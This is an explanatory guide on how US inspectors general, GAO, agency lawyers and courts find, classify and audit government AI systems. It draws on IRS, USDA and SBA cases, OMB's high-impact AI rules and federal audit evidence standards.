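# How Inspectors General and Government Lawyers Assess AI Systems

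## Who reviews government AI, and the questions they must answer

Government agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort cases, spot likely fraud, answer the public's questions and draft documents. Officials act on the results, which can cost a person money or delay a benefit. In the United States, several bodies check whether officials should rely on the software. Inspectors general are watchdogs inside individual agencies, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the executive branch for Congress. Agencies' own lawyers and the courts also review these systems, as do state auditors and ombudsmen for state programmes. All of these bodies existed before government used machine learning, and they mostly review AI with powers that legislators wrote for other purposes.

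The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses AI to help choose which tax returns to examine, as GAO (2026) describes. When a model scores a return as likely to contain an error, the return goes to an examiner, who asks the taxpayer for proof. Some examinations end with no change to the tax owed, and the taxpayer has gathered receipts for nothing. IRS officials told GAO that without good models the agency may be less able to reduce the number of such cases, according to FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency's 'AI efforts will not succeed,' GAO says* (2026).

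In 2026 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the watchdog for the IRS, reviewed five AI uses that help the agency select its work. All five were "high-impact", the federal label for AI that weighs heavily in decisions with serious effects on people. Two of them had no impact assessment (a written record of a system's purpose, data, benefits and risks), according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026). IRS staff said they had checked the data and found it fit for use, but TIGTA found no testing records for four of the five uses, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*. The IRS's internal web page for the data warehouse behind all five advised users not to rely on it instead of the source systems when making operational decisions.

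The missing records concern checks on the input data, which staff may well have made without writing them down. Even a complete record of those checks would not show taxpayers how often the flagged returns turned out to contain errors.

### The reviewers and what they can do

| Reviewer | When it enters | Records it can demand | Reports to | Can it stop a system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | When it chooses, usually once a system is running | All the agency's records; outsiders' documents and data by subpoena | Agency head and Congress | No; it recommends |
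| GAO | On its own initiative, or when a chamber or committee of Congress asks | Agency records, by lawsuit if need be; some outsiders' records by subpoena | Congress | No; it recommends |
| Agency counsel | Before use, and again when someone sues | Whatever colleagues in the agency hand over | Agency leadership | Only by persuading the leadership |
| Court | When an affected person or group sues | The record behind the agency's decision, sometimes more | Nobody; higher courts review its rulings | Yes, within the case before it |
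| State auditor | On its own plan or at the legislature's request | Varies with state law | Legislature and public | Usually not |
| Ombudsman | When someone complains | Usually the complainant's file | The complainant, often the legislature too | Usually not |

The entries for state auditors and ombudsmen are generalisations because each state writes its own law. Federal statute sets out the powers of inspectors general and GAO in some detail, and those details matter when they review AI.

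Congress set up the inspectors general in the Inspector General Act of 1978. An inspector general works under the general supervision of the agency head, but *Establishment and purpose of Offices of Inspector General*, a section of the U.S. Code, bars the head from preventing an audit, an investigation or a subpoena. The Code's section on the office's authority gives the inspector general access to all of the agency's own records unless a statute expressly names the inspector general and limits that access. For an AI system, those records include validation reports, version logs, override records and the emails in which somebody chose the threshold. If agency staff refuse to provide records, the inspector general cannot subpoena them and instead reports the refusal to the agency head. The inspector general can subpoena outsiders, such as the vendor that built the model, and a federal district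 court can enforce those subpoenas.

Under their general subpoena authority, inspectors general can demand documents, data and physical things, but not testimony. In its report *IG Subpoena Authority Act* (2018), the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform backed a bill to add testimony, but the general authority still doesn't cover it. This could hinder reviews of AI systems, because the only person who knows why a model ignores certain fields may be an engineer who has left the vendor.

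GAO can evaluate any federal programme on its own initiative, and must do so when either House orders it or a committee with jurisdiction asks. Its study of AI at the IRS, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), went to congressional requesters. If an agency withholds a record, the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, can demand it in writing. If the agency still refuses after 20 days, the Comptroller General can report the refusal to the President and Congress, then sue after 20 more days. The U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records* lists exceptions, including foreign intelligence and some records whose release the President or the White House budget director certifies would substantially impair government operations. GAO can subpoena an outside party's records only if a law or the party's own agreement already gives it access.

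A clause in a purchase contract can decide whether GAO ever sees how a model was tested. Roughly 80% of the IRS's AI uses in June 2025 involved contracting, FedScoop reported from GAO's study. In FedScoop's *GAO issues AI accountability framework for agencies*, Taka Ariga, then GAO's chief data scientist, warned in 2021 that it would be "detrimental long term" if vendors could shield their intellectual property from auditors.

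Neither inspectors general nor GAO can shut down an agency's AI system. Section 422 of title 5 of the U.S. Code bars an agency from giving its inspector general responsibility for operating a programme, which helps explain why the office advises rather than manages. After a GAO recommendation, the U.S. Code gives the agency head 180 days to send Congress and GAO a written statement of action taken or planned. After an inspector general's audit, the agency head has six months to decide what to do, and can legally close the matter by deciding that no action is necessary. An agency can therefore meet both deadlines without changing the system.

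Public disclosure and executive branch policy both put pressure on agencies to act. The U.S. Code's *Duties and responsibilities* requires an inspector general to post a recommendation online within three days of sending the final version to the agency head. Executive branch policy requires agencies themselves to safely discontinue high-impact AI that falls short of the minimum safeguards, as ExecutiveGov notes, and a watchdog's finding can make that duty very hard to ignore.

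Federal courts are the exception, because they can set aside an unlawful decision and order an agency to stop applying a policy. But a court can act only after somebody sues, and a taxpayer who never learns that a model picked their return for audit has little reason to. Agency counsel often see a system before anyone outside the agency does, when the leadership can stop it on their advice at almost no cost. They cannot compel anything, though, and they will later have to defend whatever they cleared. An inspector general takes legal advice from separate counsel, so the lawyer who approved a system does not advise the people auditing it.

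### Lawful, controlled, working

These bodies ask three basic questions about an AI system: whether its use is lawful, whether that use is controlled, and whether the system works. A use is controlled if the agency has policies, approvals and records that would catch a fault. Government auditing has long made similar distinctions. *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), GAO's framework for holding AI in government to account, quotes auditing standards that cover whether officials use their authority in compliance with the law and whether programmes achieve their objectives. Separate federal standards cover internal control.

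The answers to these questions can differ for the same system. Suppose a state agency pays a winter heating allowance and uses a model to flag claims that look improper. An officer who receives a flag holds the payment until the claimant sends more documents.

The agency's lawyer finds the use lawful because the statute lets the agency verify any claim before paying, and claimants get notice and can appeal. An auditor finds the use controlled because there is an approved impact assessment, a named owner, a log of model versions and an officer's signature on every held claim. The agency then takes the unusual step of having staff investigate all of one month's claims from scratch, without telling them which ones the model flagged. Of 10,000 claims, 300 were improper. The model had flagged 400, and 48 of those were improper, so its precision (the share of flags that were right) was 12%. The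 other 352 held payments belonged to people who had claimed correctly.

Whether the model works depends on what it is used for. It finds improper claims at four times the 3% rate of random selection, so the agency could sensibly use it to decide which claims an officer reads first. But its output is a poor reason to withhold heating money in January.

If the developers add marital status to the inputs where state law forbids using it, precision might rise to 60%, but the use would become unlawful. If an analyst runs an accurate, legal model from a laptop with no approval or log, it works this month, but nobody will notice when it stops working.

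The questions are related. A lawyer who learns of the 12% figure may doubt that the agency can defend holding payments on such flags, and an agency without logs will struggle to measure anything. Still, a yes to one question doesn't establish a yes to another, and some questions take far more work to answer. A lawyer can read a statute in a few days and an auditor can check a list of documents in about as long, but measuring precision took a team of investigators and 10,000 claims. That difference probably explains much of why a system can pass legal review and a documentation check when nobody has measured whether it works. TIGTA's reported findings on control at the IRS are mostly unfavourable, but they don't establish whether the flags were right.

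### Two things "credible" can mean

People in this field use "credible" to describe both systems and assessments. A system is credible when evidence justifies trusting its outputs for a stated use. The heating model, for example, might be credible for ordering a queue but is not for holding payments. An assessment is credible when people who did not carry it out can rely on it. A rigorous audit may show that a system deserves no trust. A good system may also lack a credible assessment, and on the reported facts, the IRS models could be good systems supported only by their developers' word.

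The September 2020 expert forum behind GAO's AI framework emphasised how auditors should develop "credible assurance assessments" of AI systems. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that outside stakeholders and the public do not see organisations' internal audits as credible and independent, partly because methods vary between organisations and partly because the results are seldom shared outside them. Inspectors general also work inside their agencies, but the law addresses both problems by requiring their audits to follow the Comptroller General's standards and their recommendations to be posted online. A programme office's validation of its own model is usually subject to neither requirement, however competent the staff.

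GAO said in 2021 that a new method was needed because principles for responsible AI were plentiful, but there was little information on how to apply them in a way that allowed outside audit. AI systems are also hard to inspect, either because their workings are inherently difficult to understand or because vendors keep them secret. GAO wrote that auditors "need a toolkit to evaluate this changing technology". FedScoop, in its own words rather than GAO's, described a broader need at the time. It said inspectors general, legal counsels and other compliance staff needed a framework to carry out their own credible assessments, whether or not Congress had asked for an audit. It also reported that an earlier attempt at the Defense Department, around 2018, ran into trouble because there was no standard definition of AI and no inventory of systems to assess.

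The framework covers governance, data, performance and monitoring, and it serves auditors better than lawyers because only one of its 31 key practices is compliance with the law. Its questions help only reviewers who can get the answers and judge them, and it did not remove the obstacles to doing so. Two years later, in his Senate committee testimony *Artificial Intelligence*, Ariga (2023) repeated the difficulties that the forum's experts had named: agencies' need for technical expertise, limited understanding of how AI reaches its decisions, and limited access to information about commercially bought systems.

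### Kinds of review

Reviewers also produce different kinds of reports, which readers often confuse. An audit compares an agency's practices with stated criteria, under the Comptroller General's standards, and ends in findings and recommendations. An inspection or evaluation usually addresses a narrower question in less time, under standards the inspectors general set themselves. The U.S. Code requires inspectors general to list audit, inspection and evaluation reports in their semiannual reports to Congress and to count investigative reports separately. The label matters because the six-month deadline for an agency's decision applies, by its terms, to audit reports.

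Investigators examine whether particular people broke the law or the rules. They would handle the case if the heating model's vendor had invented its test results. An inspector general with reasonable grounds to suspect a federal crime must report it to the Attorney General.

A lawyer writing a legal opinion assesses whether a described course of action is lawful and normally takes the description as given, so an untested claim can go unchallenged. If the programme office writes that the model "identifies improper claims", counsel will analyse the lawfulness of a tool that identifies improper claims. An auditor who then checks whether the file contains a signed legal opinion will find one. Both will have done what their task required without considering the 12%.

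The work follows a rough order. Reviewers first have to find the system and determine which rules apply to it, then decide what evidence would be good enough to support a finding. Lawyers examine the legal authority for the use, ideally before it starts. Auditors read the documents behind the system, and testers compare its output with independently established answers. Appeal bodies and courts review individual decisions. Chat tools need separate methods because they can answer the same question differently on different days. Finally, someone has to consider the legal and technical findings together and get the agency to act on them.

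## Finding the system and deciding which rules apply

Most reviews of a government AI system begin with the agency's own list of the AI it uses. A December 2020 executive order required agencies to publish these inventories, and Congress put the requirement into law two years later in the Advancing American AI Act. Each entry describes one use case, meaning one application of AI to one task. Agencies update the inventory at least once a year, send it to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, and post a public version. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt.

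### Inventories and their gaps

The IRS listed 126 active AI uses in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. The public could see fewer than half of them because the other 65 were either too sensitive to publish or research projects exempt from publication. For its March 2026 report, GAO checked the full internal list for empty required fields and contradictory dates. More than a quarter of the entries had no information on how the use would benefit the agency.

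GAO also looked for AI uses missing from the list. Its auditors identified possible omissions from other IRS documents and interviewed the officials responsible. They found several AI-enabled tools that IRS officials said the agency had contracted for to help build criminal cases. Such tools probably need more scrutiny than most of the 126 uses on the list.

The definition of AI also determines what goes in the inventory. IRS officials told GAO that the definition kept changing in government-wide guidance. OMB currently counts any machine learning, however simple, but excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A machine-learning fraud screen and a rule-based one could therefore delay the same claimant for the same reason, but only the first would belong in the inventory.

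The Department of Agriculture (USDA) compiles its AI inventory by asking the staff who own each use to report it every year. The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA*, published in May 2026, says the department reported 82 operational uses for 2024. The inspectors could not verify that this list was complete or accurate, because USDA relied entirely on self-reporting. The same report found that USDA had met the requirement to publish an inventory every year. Both judgements are right, since an agency can publish its inventory on time and still miss systems.

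An annual list also goes out of date quickly. The USDA inspectors used the 2024 inventory until their fieldwork ended in March 2026, because the department did not publish its 2025 inventory until January 2026.

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which lends to small firms, had even less information for a reviewer to use. It published no inventories for 2021 through 2024, according to a GAO study reported by the trade news site MeriTalk, and its first public one, in March 2026, had seven entries. SBA did give GAO an internal list of 21 uses from 2024, FedScoop reported, but officials said all of them had been decommissioned, paused or never deployed as of March 2025. MeriTalk also reported that SBA had left an earlier machine-learning tool, which it had used to review pandemic loans, out of its inventory.

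### Contracts, security authorizations and interviews

Spending records can reveal a system that the inventory omits. In January 2026 SBA signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir, a data analytics company, which federal records listed as "SBA Fraud Prevention Pilot and Bootcamp". FedScoop noticed it within days and reported it in *SBA turns to Palantir after Minnesota fraud allegations spark national probe*. The contract description did not mention AI, so a reviewer who searched only for that term would have missed the contract. Contract searches also miss models that an agency builds itself (roughly a fifth of AI uses at the IRS involved no contractor), and they can miss AI features that a vendor adds to software the agency bought years ago.

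A reviewer can also ask for security authorizations. Before a federal information system goes live, a senior official is supposed to review its security controls, accept the remaining risk and sign an authorization to operate. USDA requires one for every IT system and keeps the paperwork in a central database, so the database should be a fairly complete list of the department's software. However, 73 of the 82 AI uses began operating without an authorization and had no record in the database, so a reviewer who started there would have found nine at most. Two of the other nine lacked required documents.

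The inspectors blamed USDA for putting AI adoption ahead of security and governance controls. Without the missing authorizations, management had no assurance that security controls were in place. Authorization status doesn't show whether the 73 uses without authorizations or the nine with them produced correct answers. A platform can also gain AI features after it is authorized, and USDA has promised a process for checking authorized systems for such additions.

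Interviews can fill some of these gaps if the right people still work at the agency. In the 2025 staff cuts, the IRS research and analytics group lost 63 employees who had worked full- or part-time on AI, officials there told GAO. Staff are also unlikely to volunteer that they use a chatbot their IT department never approved. The USDA inspectors call this unapproved use "shadow AI" and warn that poor inventories encourage it. Network traffic logs are probably a better way to find it than interviews.

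Each source misses different systems, so a reviewer learns most by comparing the sources. A contract with no matching inventory entry is worth following up, as is an inventory entry with no security authorization. Auditors can also work backwards from decisions by asking the officer who puts a payment on hold or opens an examination how the case reached them, and then tracing the software that sent it.

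### What OMB requires of high-impact AI

The main federal rules come from OMB's April 3, 2025 memo *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, usually called M-25-21. It binds agencies but, in OMB's words, "does not create rights or obligations for the public". It does not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies need not follow its risk practices.

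The strictest rules apply only to high-impact AI. OMB defines this as AI whose output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include a person's civil rights or privacy, access to credit, employment or government services, health and safety, and critical infrastructure. OMB says a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision.

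OMB also lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact when AI is a principal basis for the decision. They include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and detecting fraudulent use of government services. An official who decides that a use in one of these categories does not meet the definition must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing. The agency must then publish a summary of that decision and its justification, as far as the law allows.

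For each high-impact use, an agency must carry out seven minimum practices:

| Practice | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Test the system, identify expected benefits and plan for risks; if it cannot see the code, model or data, query the service or give the vendor test data |
| Impact assessment | Before deployment, document purpose, benefits, data, effects on rights, costs and reassessment dates, with an independent reviewer's comments and a signature accepting the risk |
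| Monitoring | Keep testing, with periodic human review, for harm and for changes in the system, its data or its context |
| Training | Train and assess the people who operate the system |
| Human oversight | Provide oversight and accountability suited to the use, with a fail-safe where practicable |
| Remedies | Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |
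| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate, and use what they report |

None of the seven requires an agency to tell people that AI contributed to a decision about them. OMB also sets no minimum level of performance. Agencies must test, but they decide what result is good enough. In the impact assessment, they may support the expected benefit with "qualitative analysis" instead of measurements. The agency behind the heating-allowance model could record the model's 12% precision, have an official accept the risk and continue to hold payments. An auditor checking only for compliance with the memo might find nothing wrong.

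Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document that they had put these practices in place. The duty to discontinue high-impact AI that falls short has two exceptions:

- **Waiver.** The chief AI officer may waive a practice for a specific system after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power, must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and must recertify it every year. The agency must publish a summary.
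- **Pilot.** A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified it and tracks it centrally. Where possible, people must be able to opt out. The agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable.

An agency has to classify its AI systems before it can tell which ones it must stop using. At USDA, the inspectors picked eight uses whose descriptions suggested high impact and asked for the supporting documents. The chief information officer's office had not performed or documented the required reviews. USDA missed the April 2026 deadline for the minimum practices, but without those reviews it could not tell which systems it had to switch off. The inspectors recommended that USDA carry out proper assessments, but not that it shut anything down. USDA agreed and estimated it would finish by September 30, 2026, almost six months after the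 deadline. TIGTA found the opposite problem at the IRS, where some uses labeled high-impact had no impact assessment.

### Which version of the rules

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, the OMB memo *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which the Biden administration issued in March 2024. M-24-10 had separate categories for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, which M-25-21 merged into a single high-impact category, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. M-25-21 kept much of the earlier approach, including the idea of minimum practices. Brookings described the new guidance as similar to the old, while the Federation of American Scientists, in *Emerging Technology*, called the new model more flexible and agency-driven. That flexibility gives reviewers more to check, because an agency's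 own classification determines whether the strict rules apply.

GAO's IRS report mentions two later documents that add requirements for certain AI purchases, an executive order of July 2025 and OMB memo M-26-04 of December 2025. For the use of AI, USDA's inspectors were still applying M-25-21 in May 2026, and SBA's inspector general was applying OMB's high-impact definition in September. Reviewers should still check for amendments when they begin and again before they publish.

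Reviewers should also judge conduct by the rules in force at the time. The IRS issued a new AI policy in February 2026, while it had GAO's draft report for comment, but GAO generally assessed the agency against its 2024 and 2025 policies. A system launched in mid-2024 began under M-24-10, and its owners could not have violated M-25-21 before OMB issued it.

### Was the SBA fraud pilot high-impact?

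SBA's Palantir contract led to a dispute over whether the agency's fraud pilot was a high-impact use of AI. In September 2026 SBA's inspector general published an advisory that criticised the agency for having no process to identify high-impact uses and gave the pilot as an example. "OIG believes this falls under OMB's definition of a high-impact use," the inspector general wrote, as quoted in FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*. Managers had told the inspector general's staff that the use "did not qualify as high impact", even though, the inspector general noted, the model could be flagging loans as fraudulent. FedScoop's article gives no further explanation from management.

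The advisory also noted that SBA had not listed the pilot in its inventory. The omission may be innocent, since the March 2026 inventory covered 2025 and SBA signed the contract in January 2026.

The effect on borrowers is the easiest part of the test to assess. A suspended borrower cannot get future small business or disaster loans or take part in some other SBA programmes, including one for federal contracting, according to a July release from SBA (2026). SBA has also referred more than 560,000 borrowers suspected of fraud to the Treasury for collection. These decisions plainly affect access to credit and government programmes, and OMB lists fraud detection among its presumed categories.

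The harder question is whether the software's output is "a principal basis" for those decisions, a phrase that OMB does not define. Management's best argument comes from a footnote in the memo, under which AI can be part of a process in a listed category without being high-impact if its output is not actually a principal basis for the decision. Managers might say that the software only suggests which loans to look at, and that a person decides whether there was fraud. SBA used AI this way during the pandemic, according to GAO. Machine learning helped pick out loan files with anomalies, and people then reviewed those files to determine whether they were ineligible or likely fraudulent.

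Whether that argument succeeds depends on what the human reviewers do. Suppose a loan office has 50,000 old files and enough staff to read 2,000, so it uses a model to rank them by risk. In one version, reviewers open each file without seeing its score, compare the application with bank and payroll records, and clear many of the borrowers. The model is a principal basis for choosing which files to open, but the suspensions are based on the records. In another version, reviewers see the label "high risk", spend four minutes on each file and almost never disagree with the label. The office would call both processes human review, but the suspensions in the second are based mainly on the model. A score can be a principal basis even if reviewers also consider something else, because OMB wrote "a principal basis" rather than "the principal basis".

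An auditor could tell the two apart by reading a sample of suspended files and checking what evidence each contains besides the flag. The rate at which reviewers agree with the model is a weaker guide, because reviewers would also agree with a very accurate model almost every time. Mixing in some unflagged files without telling the reviewers which they are would help.

Workload is another clue that an agency may be using an AI system. SBA has announced suspensions of 112,000 borrowers in California alone. At half an hour per borrower, reading those files would take about 27 people a year (56,000 hours). But SBA did not attribute these suspensions to Palantir's software, and it had announced its 6,900 suspensions in Minnesota before the contract became public. An auditor would need to find out which decisions the software influenced before drawing conclusions from the totals.

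Even a tool that only ranks cases can be high-impact if being chosen is a burden, as it is for a taxpayer under examination. The five high-impact IRS uses that TIGTA reviewed all help the agency choose its work. By contrast, a borrower whose old loan file is quietly reopened may lose nothing until somebody suspends them. SBA's managers could therefore reasonably argue that their software was not high-impact if it only ranked files and staff investigated each one independently. But in its July release, SBA said the tools would also "identify funds obtained through false or fraudulent applications for further action".

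On the public facts, the inspector general has the better argument, although nobody outside SBA can be sure without seeing how staff handled the flags. Management's position is weaker on procedure, because fraud detection is a listed category and an official who thought this use fell outside the definition should have said so in writing to the chief AI officer. Managers might reply that the presumption never applied because it covers only AI that is a principal basis for a decision. This reading would make the written determination almost pointless, because a dispute over "principal basis" is the most obvious reason to need one.

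SBA might instead have relied on the pilot exemption, though FedScoop does not report that it did. The contract was small and had a projected end date of April 4, 2026, which fits a limited trial. But the work continued, and FedScoop's *SBA enters 'new phase' with Palantir on anti-fraud efforts* reports that in July SBA announced it was formalising the pilot and beginning a new phase. After that, it would be hard to call the software a limited pilot. SBA agreed with all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to develop a better process for identifying high-impact uses, but that does not concede that this use was high-impact.

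### When an agency withholds records

Reviewers sometimes know which records they need but can't get them. GAO recently reviewed the Department of Government Efficiency's (DOGE) access to government data at six agencies. It could not establish the full extent of access by DOGE, the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, or whether security rules were followed, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*. Two of the agencies challenged GAO's authority to investigate. The review did not concern an AI system, but AI reviewers need similar records, such as permissions, logs and evidence that staff followed the rules.

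The Washington Post had earlier described emails in which a lawyer at the Department of Health and Human Services told GAO that the department's "position has not changed" and that it wanted to close out the engagement. GAO can sue for records, but the audit has to wait during the lawsuit. Pressure from Congress may work faster. When the Biden administration's Education Department regularly delayed giving GAO information, the auditors had to ask members of Congress to intervene, according to NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog*. The auditors eventually exposed errors at the department.

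If the records never arrive, the reviewer has to report exactly how much the remaining evidence supports. In another 2026 report, GAO asked 25 agencies about DOGE staff who may have served there. According to MeriTalk, nine supplied records covering 64 people, six reported that nobody met the criteria, and ten provided nothing or provided it too late. The records showed that 49 of the 64 had completed ethics training. That is about three-quarters, but the 64 came only from agencies that supplied records and may not resemble DOGE staff elsewhere. GAO reported the counts and said that it could not determine overall compliance. NOTUS reported in *Congress' Watchdog Is Still Struggling to Get Answers on DOGE* that the White House maintained staff had received training but did not supply proof. An audit report should present such an assertion as the agency's statement, not as a finding that the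 training took place.

Reviewers should state the limits of a review just as clearly when an agency cooperates. For its April 2026 report on DOGE at the National Labor Relations Board, GAO compared access requests and approvals with sign-in logs and interviewed staff. GAO stated that it covered only April 16 to July 25, 2025, and left out the earlier period to avoid overlapping with an investigation by the board's inspector general. Readers therefore know that the report does not clear anyone for the weeks before April 16.

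The same care applies to a model's test results. If an agency refuses to hand over a validation report, the reviewer could fairly write: "We requested the validation report on March 2 and April 6. The agency declined to provide it, citing its contract with the vendor. Two programme managers told us that the vendor had tested the model, but we saw no results. We could not determine how often the model's flags are correct." The reviewer shouldn't write that the agency never tested the model, because the report may exist, or that "no problems were identified", which suggests that someone was able to look. If a law or contract required the agency to provide the report, the refusal can be a separate finding.

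## The standards of evidence an auditor must meet

Once reviewers have found a system and settled which rules apply to it, they must prove what they plan to report. Federal auditors follow GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), usually called the Yellow Book. Inspector general staff who carry out inspections and evaluations follow the *Quality Standards for Inspection and Evaluation* (2020), known as the Blue Book. It is published by the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE), to which federal inspectors general belong. Neither book has separate evidence rules for AI, so a reviewer needs the same quality of proof for a fraud-detection model as for a road-building grant.

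The 2024 Yellow Book governs performance audits that begin on or after December 15, 2025, although audit offices may adopt it sooner. A performance audit examines how well a programme works or whether it follows its rules, and most audits of AI systems are of this type. A report from 2026 may still rest on the 2018 edition if the audit began before that date. The edition makes little difference to the standards of evidence, because the main changes that GAO lists are a new chapter on how audit offices manage quality and added guidance for financial audits, while the evidence rules for performance audits are in a different chapter. The Blue Book has governed inspections since January 2022, and CIGIE's own list, *Quality Standards*, shows no newer edition.

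### Sufficient, appropriate evidence

Under the Yellow Book, auditors must obtain "sufficient, appropriate evidence" for their findings and conclusions. Evidence is sufficient if there is enough of it to persuade a knowledgeable person that the findings are reasonable, according to GAO's *Requirements*, the Yellow Book text on evidence. (Courts judge agency decisions by different tests.) Appropriateness refers to the quality of the evidence. Evidence is relevant if it bears logically on the question, valid if it represents what it is supposed to represent, and reliable if other people can verify it or get consistent results.

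When the heating-allowance model flags a claim, an officer holds the payment. A log of a million scores is excellent evidence of how often the model ran, but not of whether the scores were right. According to GAO, auditors can't make up for irrelevant, invalid or unreliable evidence by collecting more of it. Records of the flagged claims that officers later rejected are more relevant, but they may still not be valid evidence, because officers may have rejected some claims only because the claimant missed a deadline for sending papers. If investigators examined each claim independently, their conclusions would be valid evidence, and reliable too if a second team reached the same answers.

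CIGIE defines these terms almost identically. The two books differ mainly in how much of the method is compulsory, and part of the difference is easy to miss because they use "should" differently. The Yellow Book includes sentences with "should" among its requirements, while in the Blue Book only "must" creates a requirement and "should" introduces advice.

| Matter | Yellow Book (audits) | Blue Book (inspections and evaluations) |
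|---|---|---|
| Basic duty | Obtain sufficient, appropriate evidence | The same, in slightly different words |
| Information from the agency's officials | Required: find out what the officials did to make sure it was reliable | Advice: independent sources may be more reliable |
| Interviews and other testimony | Required: evaluate its objectivity, credibility and reliability | Advice: unbiased, fully informed people make better sources |
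| Weighing the evidence | Required: document an overall assessment, and rest no finding on evidence that falls short | Required: document the evidence and the analysis; how to weigh them is left to judgement |
| Parts of a finding | Required where the objectives call for them: criteria, condition, cause and effect | Required: identify criteria where applicable; the other parts are advice |
| Limits of the evidence | Required: do more work, as appropriate, if the limits affect significant evidence | Advice: describe the limits in the report |

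If a programme manager says that the vendor tested the heating model, an auditor must find out what the manager did to confirm this. If the manager did nothing and no other evidence turns up, the auditor can't use the statement to support a finding that the vendor tested the model. An inspector should reach the same judgement, since the Blue Book also requires evidence that supports the findings, but no Blue Book rule requires the inspector to ask what the manager did.

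CIGIE made the Blue Book flexible on purpose, and describes its standards as guideposts for professional judgement rather than a checklist. This flexibility probably works well for a quick check of whether an agency's AI inventory has gaps. It offers less protection when an inspector has to judge whether a model's test results are reliable, because an inspector without technical training may not know what to question.

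CIGIE requires an inspection team to collectively have the competence its objectives call for, and it lets teams use outside experts who are qualified and have no conflict of interest. A review of a model's accuracy therefore needs someone who can judge accuracy, which makes it much harder to staff than a review of whether the agency completed an impact assessment.

Inspectors general also publish work that may follow neither the Yellow Book nor the Blue Book. CIGIE reserves the words "inspection" and "evaluation" for work that meets Blue Book standards, and every such report must include a statement that it does. Before giving an advisory, such as the one on SBA's fraud pilot, as much weight as an audit, a reader should look for a statement of the standards the staff followed.

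### Physical, documentary and testimonial evidence

Both books sort evidence by form. Physical evidence comes from the reviewer's own inspection or observation of people, property or events. Documentary evidence is recorded information, such as contracts, spreadsheets and database extracts. Testimonial evidence comes from interviews, questionnaires or public hearings.

The strength of a piece of evidence depends on more than its form. GAO gives auditors a set of comparisons for judging it, but warns that these are not enough by themselves. Evidence that auditors observe or compute directly is generally more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly. Original documents are better than copies, so an export from the live system is better than a screenshot of a dashboard. A knowledgeable outsider with no stake in the result is a better source than the agency's management. Witnesses are more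 reliable when they have direct knowledge of the subject and can speak freely, which for an AI system may mean interviewing claims officers without the manager who bought the system present.

Evidence is also more reliable when the organisation that produced it has effective internal controls. At USDA, 73 of 82 AI uses began operating without a security authorization, so an auditor would have less reason to assume that a log from one of those 73 was unaltered.

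Model logs are documentary evidence. A good log can establish which version of a model scored each case and when. An auditor relying on one would want to know whether the software wrote each entry automatically and who has permission to edit or delete entries. Even a log that nobody can edit doesn't establish whether the model's answers were right.

The strength of test results as evidence depends on who did the testing. A validation report from the vendor or the programme office is documentary evidence from a party that wants the model to pass. It establishes that someone recorded a test with certain results. If the agency also hands over the case-by-case results, the auditor can recalculate the headline figure. This would expose an arithmetic error or a convenient choice of measure, but not a mistake in the answers the testers treated as correct. The strongest evidence comes from a test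 that the auditors run themselves on cases with independently established answers. Such a test is also the most expensive, and it covers only the cases and the version tested.

Vendors' written statements need care because they can look like documentary evidence. CIGIE counts emails, letters and memoranda as sources of testimony, while GAO lists existing letters as documentary evidence. Under either classification, a vendor's email saying its model is 95% accurate proves only that the vendor made the claim. Auditors may also ask management for a written representation that its information is accurate and complete, which attaches an official's name to the claim but adds no measurement.

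Testimony is most useful when combined with documents. An engineer can explain why a log has a gap in March, and an auditor can then check the explanation against deployment records. IRS staff told TIGTA that their data was fit for use, but TIGTA found no testing records for most of the uses it reviewed. Without that corroboration, an auditor can report what staff said but cannot rely on it for a finding about the quality of the data.

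### What GAO asks of computer-processed data

Most evidence about an AI system comes from computers. GAO's separate guidance on such evidence, *Assessing Data Reliability* (2019), covers data from any outside organisation, including an audited agency and its contractors. Auditors have to decide whether the data suit the audit's purpose and are complete and accurate enough for it, even when they name the source of a figure.

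Auditors need to assess the reliability of data whenever the data will materially support a finding, conclusion or recommendation. Background figures, such as the size of a programme, usually need only the best available source and an attribution. The amount of work depends on how important the data are to the report, how strong the corroborating evidence is and how much harm an error could do. Auditors generally start with interviews, system documentation and some basic tests, and do more work if doubts remain.

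As basic tests of the heating model's log, the auditor might compare the number of scored claims with the number the agency received, then look for missing scores, duplicate claim numbers and scores outside the range the model can produce. The dates should also be in a sensible order. If an officer held a payment before the model scored the claim, either the clock is wrong or the officer had another reason for the hold, and the auditor would need to know which before blaming the model for the delay.

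If those tests leave doubts, the auditor can trace records to or from their source documents. Checking log entries against the matching case files will reveal wrong entries and claims that don't belong in the log, but not claims missing from it. An auditor who suspects missing claims has to start from the case files. A large enough random sample lets the auditor estimate the error rate for the whole log. The IRS's warning to staff not to rely on its data warehouse in place of the source systems would be a good reason to do this kind of tracing.

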